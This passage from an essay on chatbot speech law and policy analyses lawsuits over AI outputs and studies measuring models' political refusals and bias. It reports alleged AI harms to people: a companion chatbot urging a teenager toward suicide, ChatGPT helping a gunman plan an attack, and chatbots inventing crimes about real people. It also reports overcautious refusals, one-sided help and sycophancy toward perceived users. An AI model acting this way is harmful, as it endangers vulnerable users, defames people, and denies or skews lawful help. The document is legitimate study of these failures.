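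OpenAI's exercise also suggests that people may be more permissive about particular requests than about general questions. A survey question about whether AI should be able to offend religious believers invites people to picture the worst example, while ranking four answers to a request makes them think about someone who wants something specific. The participants' preferences led to proposals on erotica and tailored political content that OpenAI considered too risky to adopt, so the company seems to have been more cautious than the participants on those subjects.

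Mchangama himself replies that democracies "are not mere megaphones for majorities". Constitutions protect some rights from ordinary votes, and a developer could do the same by promising that its model will help with lawful criticism of governments, religions and national symbols, whatever a survey finds. Public input could decide the rest. Article 19 would be a sensible basis for the promise, because its list of reasons for restricting speech does not include giving offence. The list does include public morals, which a majority might use to justify restricting blasphemy, but the UN Human Rights Committee says that limits based on morals must not derive from a single tradition. An independent board could check whether the developer keeps its promise.

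This is the best way to combine the three designs, but it is weaker in legitimacy. Citizens or their representatives usually adopt a constitution before it can overrule them. Nobody would have voted for a developer's list of fixed rights, and people who lost an argument over blasphemy could fairly ask why a company and some human rights lawyers get the last word.

Developers can avoid part of this conflict by using public input to set defaults that users can change. If most people want a chatbot that doesn't mock religion, that can be the default, and a satirist can change it. OpenAI has suggested it might eventually offer several defaults that reflect different values. Adjustable defaults won't satisfy people who object to anyone generating such jokes, but they are objecting to what others choose to read and write.

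### Which public?

Huang and colleagues consulted only Americans, and OpenAI's participants all had to read English. A different sample could produce different rules. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that 29 per cent of Americans, but only 9 per cent of Brazilians, would let users post offensive content to criticise certain groups.

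A country's overall support for free speech doesn't reliably predict its attitude to AI. Pakistan ranks near the bottom of the 33 countries surveyed for overall support, yet NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* places Pakistan and India among the most permissive towards AI-generated speech. Madhyamam Online's *India ranks 24th in global free speech support index* lists India, Hungary and Indonesia among the countries most tolerant of political deepfakes, and France, Britain and Germany among the least tolerant.

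A single worldwide vote would let the most populous countries write everyone's rules. Separate national votes would respect local opinion but could harm minorities within a country. The Future of Free Speech (2025) found that people in Lebanon and elsewhere had become more willing since 2021 to let their government prevent statements approving of homosexual relationships. Voters there might forbid a chatbot from giving a gay teenager the answer he needs when he asks whether something is wrong with him.

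It may make more sense to choose participants by who would bear the harm than by where they live. Women whose photos a stranger could turn into pornography have a stake in the rules on sexual images whatever country they live in, so a sample should include many of them. An epidemic could reach anyone, so a worldwide sample is appropriate for limits on pathogen instructions. For an explicit story that affects only its adult reader, the public should decide only the default setting.

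## Whether companies are liable when an output leads to harm

People who had no say in a model's rules can still sue over what it generates. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery case, when he was actually the whistleblower. He never took the company to trial, but late in 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT cut off any answer that was about to include his name. OpenAI had most likely installed a filter to prevent another false statement about him, and it blocked true statements as well.

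A company that may have to pay damages for an answer has a good reason to stop giving it. Lawsuits can therefore limit outputs without any legislature passing a rule, and because developers sell much the same model everywhere, a jury in one county can affect what people read in other states. A verdict is also vaguer than a statute, because it establishes only that a company did wrong on one occasion, and the company's lawyers have to guess which other answers are too risky. The First Amendment limits such suits, since *New York Times v. Sullivan* treats an award of damages as state action, but the extent of that limit depends on how courts classify chatbots.

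### A speaker or a defective product

A plaintiff can treat a chatbot's answer as a harmful statement, like a passage in a book, or treat the chatbot as a badly designed product, like a car with weak brakes. The second approach appeals to plaintiffs because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. Under free speech law, by contrast, even a private person who sues over a defamatory falsehood must prove some fault, as the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974).

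| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The company supplied a product with a defective design or an inadequate warning, and the defect caused the injury | Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether the alleged defect is just its words |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury | Whether the duty extends to what a user decides to do, especially a crime |
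| Defamation | The company communicated a false and damaging statement about the plaintiff to someone else, with some degree of fault | Whose fault counts when no person wrote the statement |

Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use a chart much like a compass. A chatbot that tells a forager that a mushroom is safe resembles the encyclopedia. A complaint that a chatbot app lets children sign up without an age check is different because it concerns how the software works.

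Companies will find it hard to rely on Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content because a chatbot's user writes only the question, while a social network's users write the posts themselves.

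### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, spent much of his last year talking to chatbots that play characters on the app Character.AI. His conversations with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* became romantic and sexual. He killed himself in February 2024. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, the chatbot had urged him moments earlier to come home to it. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging that they had designed the app defectively, acted negligently and failed to warn families of the danger.

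The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of them go ahead, but accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, as booksellers sometimes can for their readers. A verdict could change the app for millions of other users who were not in court, though using customers' rights against the mother of a customer who died is uncomfortable.

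Conway declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output is speech, drawing partly on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. She thought the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She left the question open, and could have decided that the output was speech after hearing evidence about how the model works.

The judge also treated the app as a product, but only for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore base a claim on the app's failure to confirm users' ages. The order is less clear about training a chatbot to sound affectionate, a design choice that people experience entirely through words.

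FIRE (2025) urged Conway in a brief to let an appeals court consider the speech question immediately, arguing that she had overlooked both the developer's choices in training the model and the user's part in steering the conversation. It also pointed out that courts have long rejected suits against musicians, game makers, publishers and broadcasters over ideas that supposedly harmed someone. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), for example, a federal appeals court overturned an award to the family of a 14-year-old who died after trying something he had read about in a magazine, because the article had not incited him to do it. These precedents are a serious obstacle for plaintiffs like Garcia. But people wrote the magazine article, and it could not respond to a particular boy's messages for months as a chatbot can.

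FIRE also worried that one early ruling could settle the law for decades. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which an appeals court read Section 230 as granting broad immunity and hundreds of courts followed. The companies in *Garcia* agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, before any appeals court had decided whether the output was speech. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

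Character Technologies had already changed its product without a verdict. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators had also been pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, is accused of the shooting. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed another federal suit in August.

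Joshi's complaint describes hundreds of chats over several months. Ikner talked about loneliness, rejection and depression, and ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist. When he asked about suicide, it often gave statistics and referred him to a hotline only twice. He asked about earlier school shootings and how many deaths would bring national news coverage. ChatGPT identified guns from his photos and explained how to use them. It also told him the student union was busiest around weekday lunchtimes. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and what would happen to the gunman. Joshi says ChatGPT answered without flagging the conversation for a person to review.

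These are allegations, and OpenAI denied wrongdoing in what it called "this terrible crime", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In autumn 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the cases. In one of them, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's later report, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, says OpenAI sought to dismiss three suits by arguing that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, "much less a defective one" in Law360's words.

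OpenAI's argument about knowledge is strong if one looks at each question separately. Thousands of students could innocently ask when the student union is busy. A student at the university probably knows the answer already, which also makes it hard to show that this answer caused any deaths. None of the questions Joshi quotes announces a plan. In *Tarasoff* (1976), by contrast, a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a particular woman, and the California Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens.

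Joshi's case depends on the whole conversation. She argues that anyone who had read it would have recognised the danger, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats gave it access to much of the same information. Under negligence law, she could win without proving that OpenAI knew about Ikner. She would need to prove that the company should have foreseen that some users would plan attacks, that a reasonable company would have installed a system to detect them, and that the system would have prevented this one.

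Such a system would lead staff to read innocent people's conversations. If ChatGPT handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 10,000 innocent conversations to read daily. Some of those users would be novelists or frightened students who had just heard about a shooting. OpenAI might reasonably review only the most alarming cases, but then a jury would have to decide whether Ikner's was one of them.

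Joshi's evidence that ChatGPT is a product is mixed. She notes that OpenAI uses the word on its website, which proves little, since publishers also call books products. Her stronger evidence is that OpenAI sells the same software to millions of people. This is compatible with her claim that ChatGPT tailored its help to one man, because identical products can fail in different ways. She can argue that every user got the same defect, a system that kept conversations going when it should have interrupted them.

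### When speech helps a criminal

Joshi, a widow suing OpenAI over a shooting, has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the outputs are speech, she would have to show that they are unprotected or that her claim can succeed despite their protection.

Incitement law fits these cases poorly. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who said at a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because Ohio's law punished mere advocacy as well as deliberate incitement to imminent lawless action. An answer about lunchtimes advocates nothing, even if the person who asked attacks somebody within the hour. The chatbot's message to Sewell was closer to an appeal to act, but "come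 home" is ambiguous, and suicide is not a crime in most of the United States. In both cases, it is also hard to identify anyone who intended the result.

The exception for speech integral to a crime comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949). A union of ice sellers had picketed a wholesaler to make it agree not to supply non-union sellers, though state law prohibited such agreements. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the picketing because it was part of an illegal scheme. The exception covers people who order a murder or give a burglar the alarm code, but not everyone whose words help a criminal, such as a locksmith who unknowingly teaches a burglar in an evening class.

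Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". A person who knowingly helped plan the attack might well face such charges, but someone who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would not be an accomplice, and a court can't just assume that a model suspected something. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had guilty intent, and nothing in Joshi's account of the chats suggests that an employee had read them.

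The hardest cases involve true information that helps a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the relatives of three people murdered in Maryland sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual that the hired killer had followed. However, Paladin had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended the book to help criminals, and the book openly encouraged murder. A chemistry publisher could not honestly concede that intent. OpenAI will say that it couldn't either, since it sells ChatGPT for homework and office work.

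A manual and a long conversation are dangerous in different ways. Every copy of *Hit Man* made its purpose plain, but Paladin knew nothing about its individual readers, who had to work out how the advice applied to their own plans. Almost every answer Joshi quotes could appear in a harmless article, but together the answers addressed one man's guns, university and state of mind, and he could ask a follow-up question whenever he got stuck. A human adviser answering him would learn more with each question, and continuing to help would eventually look like complicity.

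The law would treat that adviser differently from a publisher because of what the adviser knew. With a chatbot, the warning signs are in the transcript, but the people who could be blamed haven't read it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding an Islamic State attack, partly because they had provided a general service and had not consciously helped with the attack. That reasoning favours OpenAI if Joshi has to prove that it knowingly assisted a crime. It helps OpenAI less against a claim that the company carelessly built a system that couldn't recognise danger, so plaintiffs prefer to describe chatbots as products.

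### False statements about real people

Defamation law has long allowed lawsuits over false statements, so the law can cover chatbots without classifying them as products. But courts still have to decide what a company knew.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day. Two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck sent two letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025 and sued that October over 22 later outputs, including claims that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man. Google doesn't claim the statements are true.

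In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused on July 24 to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit. The judge did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck. Delaware allows a suit to continue if the plaintiff could possibly win, and Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory.

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown that anyone else received the statements. He pointed to two people who had asked him about accusations they got from Google's AI, and to AI-generated text stating that the system had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Other text it generated stated that Google deliberately built it to damage people like him. Adams accepted both statements at this early stage because she couldn't rule out that they were accurate. They are very weak evidence, because a system that invented a criminal record for Starbuck could just as easily have invented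 the number of users.

Starbuck's letters are better evidence. As a public figure, he must prove actual malice under *Sullivan*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. When the defendant is a company, he must prove this about the people responsible for the publication. No editor approves the new sentences a model writes for each reader. But if Starbuck told the responsible people at Google which falsehoods its AI was repeating, and they could have stopped it but did nothing, a jury might find actual malice, though nobody had yet shown the judge what the letters said.

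A Georgia judge had reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because it had warned users about errors, the journalist didn't believe the answer, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew it was probably false. In Starbuck's suit against Google, Judge Adams distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had seen evidence, while she had only Starbuck's allegations. She also declined to decide yet what effect Google's warnings should have. A newspaper can't escape liability by printing a general warning on its front page, and if such a warning were always enough for an AI company, the company could ignore repeated complaints about the same false statement.

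Liability after notice is a sensible compromise because it doesn't punish a company for a mistake that nobody could have predicted, but still gives the victim a way to have it corrected. Its weakness, as Hood's case showed, is that a developer may not know how to train a model to stop repeating a particular false claim, but can easily block a name. A politician could then use a complaint about a false accusation to suppress true ones too. Courts could reduce that risk by requiring a complainant to identify the false statement and by accepting a reasonable attempt to correct it.

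### Suing over design

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The suit cites the university shooting and the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT at length. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model and legislators ideas for new laws.

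Florida is seeking much more than compensation. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state sought civil penalties and an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. On September 28, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026), Uthmeier filed a further request in Highlands County. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

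These requests raise very different speech problems. The rule on children's data is the easiest to defend because it would apply regardless of what ChatGPT wrote. Barring all minors from ChatGPT would raise the same objection as banning companion chatbots for minors, and it would also deprive them of homework help.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gives a useful test for telling design from content. Three young men died in a high-speed crash after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block their parents' claim, because the alleged defect was a feature that encouraged speeding, and the claim didn't depend on what anybody posted. The court wasn't deciding a First Amendment question, but the same test would help with one. If a plaintiff can describe the defect without referring to what the chatbot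 said, a verdict is less likely to suppress ideas.

Age checks pass this test most easily. A court can find, without reading any conversations, that an app marketed to teenagers should have asked users' ages. Under *Paxton*, whether the checks are lawful depends partly on the material they restrict. Warnings to parents about emotional dependence nearly pass because they don't change the chatbot's answers, but they raise the usual objection to compelled disclosures.

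Crisis handling can't be fully separated from content, because a company has to examine what a user writes to recognise that the user is suicidal, and a referral to a hotline is itself a message. But a court could require a company to have a procedure, test it and repair known failures, while leaving the wording to the company. That requirement would address Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT gave the hotline response only twice, without forbidding a discussion of suicide in a novel or a philosophy class.

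Claims about flattery and engagement are harder to decide. A plaintiff can call an affectionate tone a design feature, and a company can measure how it affects the time people spend in the app. But a novelist's villain may also be seductive, and a lonely adult may want a chatbot to be kind. Courts would have a stronger basis for imposing liability over features that work regardless of the message, such as notifications that prompt a child to return to the app at night.

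Whether Florida's request for third-party guardrails would restrict speech depends on what the third party would do. If it only checked that OpenAI's safeguards worked as the company claimed, the order would resemble a safety inspection. If it chose which questions ChatGPT must refuse, a judge would be giving a private body the power to limit lawful speech, which would raise a First Amendment problem even if the court called ChatGPT a product.

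## What current models refuse, and which views the refusals favour

Developers have many reasons to make their models refuse lawful requests, including fear of lawsuits. Critics of letting companies decide what their models may generate say that such refusals amount to a speech code. Researchers can test part of that claim by sending the same lawful requests to many models and counting the refusals. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models answered most ordinary political requests, and three companies' models answered more than their predecessors had in early 2024. But many were less willing to criticise some governments than others, and some gave one side of an argument more help than the other.

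### Flyers against kings and presidents

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. It compared five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government as a whole.

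The Board sent ten models seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked, yes or no, whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target is justified, and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. With five repetitions of each request, the Board collected 13,524 answers.

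The Oversight Board sent all its requests in English, through cloud services, from an Australian internet address. It switched off the services' content filters and gave every model a standing instruction to follow the user's instructions exactly. The results therefore mostly reflect how developers trained the models, and a person using ChatGPT or the Claude app might get different answers.

The Board counted an answer as a refusal if the model didn't do the specific task, so a limerick with no criticism in it was a refusal, and so was a balanced discussion that never reached a yes or no. People labelled 1,090 answers, and the Board used those labels to build a classifier for each type of request. The counting is reliable, since the classifiers matched human judgments 97 per cent of the time on a separate sample. But the definition is strict, because many people would think a balanced discussion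 is the best possible answer to "Should I support the King?"

The models refused 14 per cent of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. These figures are averages, and the rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Refused critical material, permissive places | Refused critical material, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
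| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused a good deal about both groups to produce those averages.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. The Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) opened with this contrast, though it attributed the refusals to Anthropic's chatbot, which the Board hadn't tested.

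The gap disappeared for the other requests. Models refused 41 per cent of the opinion questions about each group, and over 90 per cent of the requests involving violence. But when models did give opinions, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, and also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones.

These two results are compatible, as Llama 4 Maverick's answers show. It never advised supporting a restrictive government, usually citing human rights, and it also advised against protesting in all five restrictive places. Across all the models, the reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57 per cent of the answers against protesting a restrictive government, compared with 12 per cent for the permissive governments. Much of this advice therefore looks like caution about the user's safety rather than approval of the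 regime. The DeepSeek models are an exception on China, where they always advised against protest and usually gave favourable opinions of the authorities.

### What could produce the gap

The Board can't say why the refusals differ, and the models' own explanations don't account for the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Trump but refused to write one against Turkey's president, on the grounds that it didn't target political figures "regardless of country".

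The most alarming possibility is that companies train their models not to offend the governments of countries where they want to do business. But Google's two models behaved very differently, with Gemini 3 Flash refusing nothing, so Google probably doesn't have a company-wide policy of deferring to governments.

A second possibility is that models learn the association from text. Much of the English-language text about criticising the Thai king is about people going to prison for it, so a model might learn that the subject is forbidden. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer. But it wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president, although Turkey enforces similar laws. Taiwan, which the Board classed as permissive, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. A general sense that some subjects are sensitive would explain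 Taiwan's rate better than knowledge of any particular law.

Training models to be cautious probably contributes too. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has trained into its models since early 2024, including avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. A protest flyer nearly fits that description, and most of the Board's models refused flyers more often than limericks. This trait can't explain why Claude wrote the flyers against Trump, but it could make the model more likely to refuse when something else about the request seems dangerous.

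The wording of the Oversight Board's request may have made it seem dangerous. The Board worries that people in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia will get less help than they would with another target. But its flyer request said the protest was in the country concerned and didn't say the user was in Australia. A flyer for a protest in Riyadh could get someone arrested. That doesn't make refusal right, since a Saudi dissident is better able to assess the danger than a model is, but it is a different failure from applying Saudi law to a user in Brisbane. The Board could find out which failure it observed by repeating the test with the protest in Brisbane.

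Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Board, thinks inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship (Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*). That is plausible, and if he is right, the problem would be easier to fix. A developer has copies of its model from before and after each stage of training, so it could run the Board's requests on each copy and see where the gap appears.

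### Fewer refusals than in 2024

The Future of Free Speech, the think tank that compared companies' rules with Article 19, has tested models repeatedly since early 2024. Its first study, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024), put 28 requests to five chatbots. Some asked for the arguments behind a controversial view, and others for a Facebook post promoting it. The chatbots gave the arguments 94 per cent of the time but wrote only 39 per cent of the posts.

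The refusals also favoured one political side. Four of the five chatbots would write a post saying that transgender women should be allowed in women's tournaments but not one saying that they shouldn't, although 69 per cent of Americans held roughly the second view in a 2023 poll. Four would also argue against banning abortion but not for banning it. The fifth, Claude 2, favoured neither side because it refused to write any of the 18 posts. The chatbots were also doing more than applying their makers' rules. ChatGPT refused eight of the requests, but OpenAI's own moderation tool flagged only one of all 28.

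For their October 2025 assessment, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent each of eight models 64 requests, 24 for arguments and 40 for posts. The topics included reparations for slavery, responsibility for the war in Ukraine, and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. They didn't count an answer as a refusal if it fulfilled the request but added counterarguments. They also scored each company out of 66 points, using 27 questions about its policies and practices.

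| Model, in order of overall score | Overall score | Arguments given | Posts written | All requests | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| Llama 4 | 58% | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 46% | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
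| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32% | 79% | 80% | 80% | |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 75% | 40% | 53% | |

The ranking mainly assesses companies, since responses to the 64 requests account for only 16 of the 66 points. The other 50 depend on factors such as published commitments to free speech, openness about training, and support for many languages. Mistral's model answered nearly everything but came sixth, partly because the company had made no commitment to free speech and had published almost nothing about its training. xAI, the only company with no rules on hate speech or disinformation, scored highest for its terms and policies. Someone who thinks a company should have a clear rule against hate speech could reasonably rank xAI lower.

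Acceptance rates for Anthropic's and Google's models roughly doubled in about a year and a half, and Claude went from writing none of the requested posts to writing 58 per cent of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers added new requests and switched from a chat window to a programming interface. But when they tried 12 requests per model both ways in 2025, the refusal rates were consistent. Only the two Chinese models refused to explain the arguments for a view, always on subjects sensitive in China.

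The private limits of 2025 therefore restricted lawful expression much less than those of 2024, at least in English and on these topics. The limits that remained mostly affected requests to write advocacy, so they matter more to campaigners than to students. However, the rates combine requests from both sides of each argument, so they don't show whether the earlier political tilt had disappeared.

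### Equal refusals, unequal answers

A model can refuse both sides of an argument equally often and still favour one of them. Suppose 100 people ask it for an essay arguing for more immigration, and another 100 ask for one arguing for less.

| What the user gets | Essay for more immigration | Essay for less immigration |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 5 | 5 |
| A few vague lines | 5 | 50 |
| A full essay with evidence | 90 | 45 |

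A supporter of immigration is twice as likely as an opponent to get a full essay. A researcher who counts only refusals will miss this difference, because the refusal rate is 5 per cent on each side.

The requests can be paired, one from each side, so that refusals always fall together and as many pairs as possible match. Five pairs then get two refusals, five get two vague answers, 45 get two full essays, and 45 get one full essay and one vague answer. A grader who treats any matching pair as fair will rate the model even-handed in 55 per cent of pairs. A lenient grader, who only checks whether the model answered both users or refused both, will put the figure at 100 per cent.

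Anthropic sent six models 1,350 such pairs of requests on 150 mostly American topics, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95 and 96 per cent for two newer Claude models.

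Anthropic tested Claude with Claude as the judge, which is a reason for suspicion, but the results were broadly similar when GPT-5 was the judge. The larger problem is that Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell it to be politically neutral, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so they may explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

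Llama 4 came last by a long way in Anthropic's test, although it had answered 95 per cent of the think tank's requests. The results are compatible because Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues weren't measuring whether models helped both sides equally. Llama refused only 9 per cent of Anthropic's requests, but it often gave the two sides unequal help.

The judges also disagreed about Llama more than about any other model. GPT-5 behaved much like the lenient grader in the example. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got better arguments and evidence, whereas Claude failed those pairs.

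Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite pattern, refusing 3 per cent of requests in Anthropic's test and 59 per cent of the Oversight Board's requests for material criticising restrictive governments. Anthropic asked mostly about American politics, with standing instructions that encourage Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints. The Board gave no such instructions, asked for flyers and limericks about foreign rulers, and counted evasive answers as refusals. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting only one would mislead readers about how often the model refuses political requests.

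### When an opinion counts as bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias differently from both. It lists five kinds: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing without a good reason. The company wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers.

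Under this definition, a model that answers "yes" when someone asks whether to support the president has shown bias. The Oversight Board would record the same answer as compliance and a balanced reply as a refusal. Grok 4 Fast, which almost never declined to give the Board an opinion, would do well on the Board's test and badly on one that used this definition. The two tests differ on what neutrality requires, as do the rules that governments have written for political content, and better measurement won't resolve that difference.

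OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than its earlier models. It also found that charged liberal questions drew more bias from its models than charged conservative ones. It estimated that under 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. This is the only figure here from real use, but it is less reassuring than it seems because most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, nearly one in a hundred of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

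### The language, the wording and the person asking

Nearly all these tests used English. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write some 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each model, language and topic, they asked for passages that were in favour, against and neutral. They then measured where the neutral passages fell on a scale whose ends were the model's own arguments for and against.

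The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. No language favoured the same side on every topic, so a company can't correct for it with a single adjustment. But the systematic part was only 12 per cent of the total variation, and the rest came from differences between requests in the same language on the same topic, such as whether the user wanted a news article or some other kind of text. A researcher who tests each topic with one sentence may therefore get results that reflect the particular request rather than how the model treats the topic.

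Only about one passage in a hundred in this study was a refusal, but a judge model rated 14.5 per cent of the paired answers as more helpful to one side. These uneven pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and they favoured the same side in all 11 models. Amayuelas and colleagues also tried three judges on the same pairs. One rated 86 per cent of them even-handed and another 97 per cent, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's test. However, the judges' ratings matched on which topics were worst and which side got more help, so those findings are more reliable than any model's exact score.

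Refusals can account for much of a model's bias score. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models analyse legally equivalent disputes when the countries change. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22 and 14 per cent of the main pairs, compared with at most 3 per cent for other models. Excluding these pairs lowered the two models' bias scores substantially. A developer that saw only the combined score wouldn't know whether to work on the refusals or the analysis.

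The answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models moved right when the request described the user as a conservative Republican, and moved left much less when it described a progressive. The rightward shift was largest in the models that started furthest left. This suggests that part of the measured lean comes from models tailoring their answers to please the sort of person who runs political tests, and that a conservative who mentions her politics may get quite different answers from the ones researchers record.

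### What happens after a refusal

None of these researchers tracked what users did after the model responded. An organiser who can't get a flyer from Claude might write it herself, get one from Grok in a minute, or give up. The effect on political expression depends on how many people do each of these things, which refusal rates don't measure.

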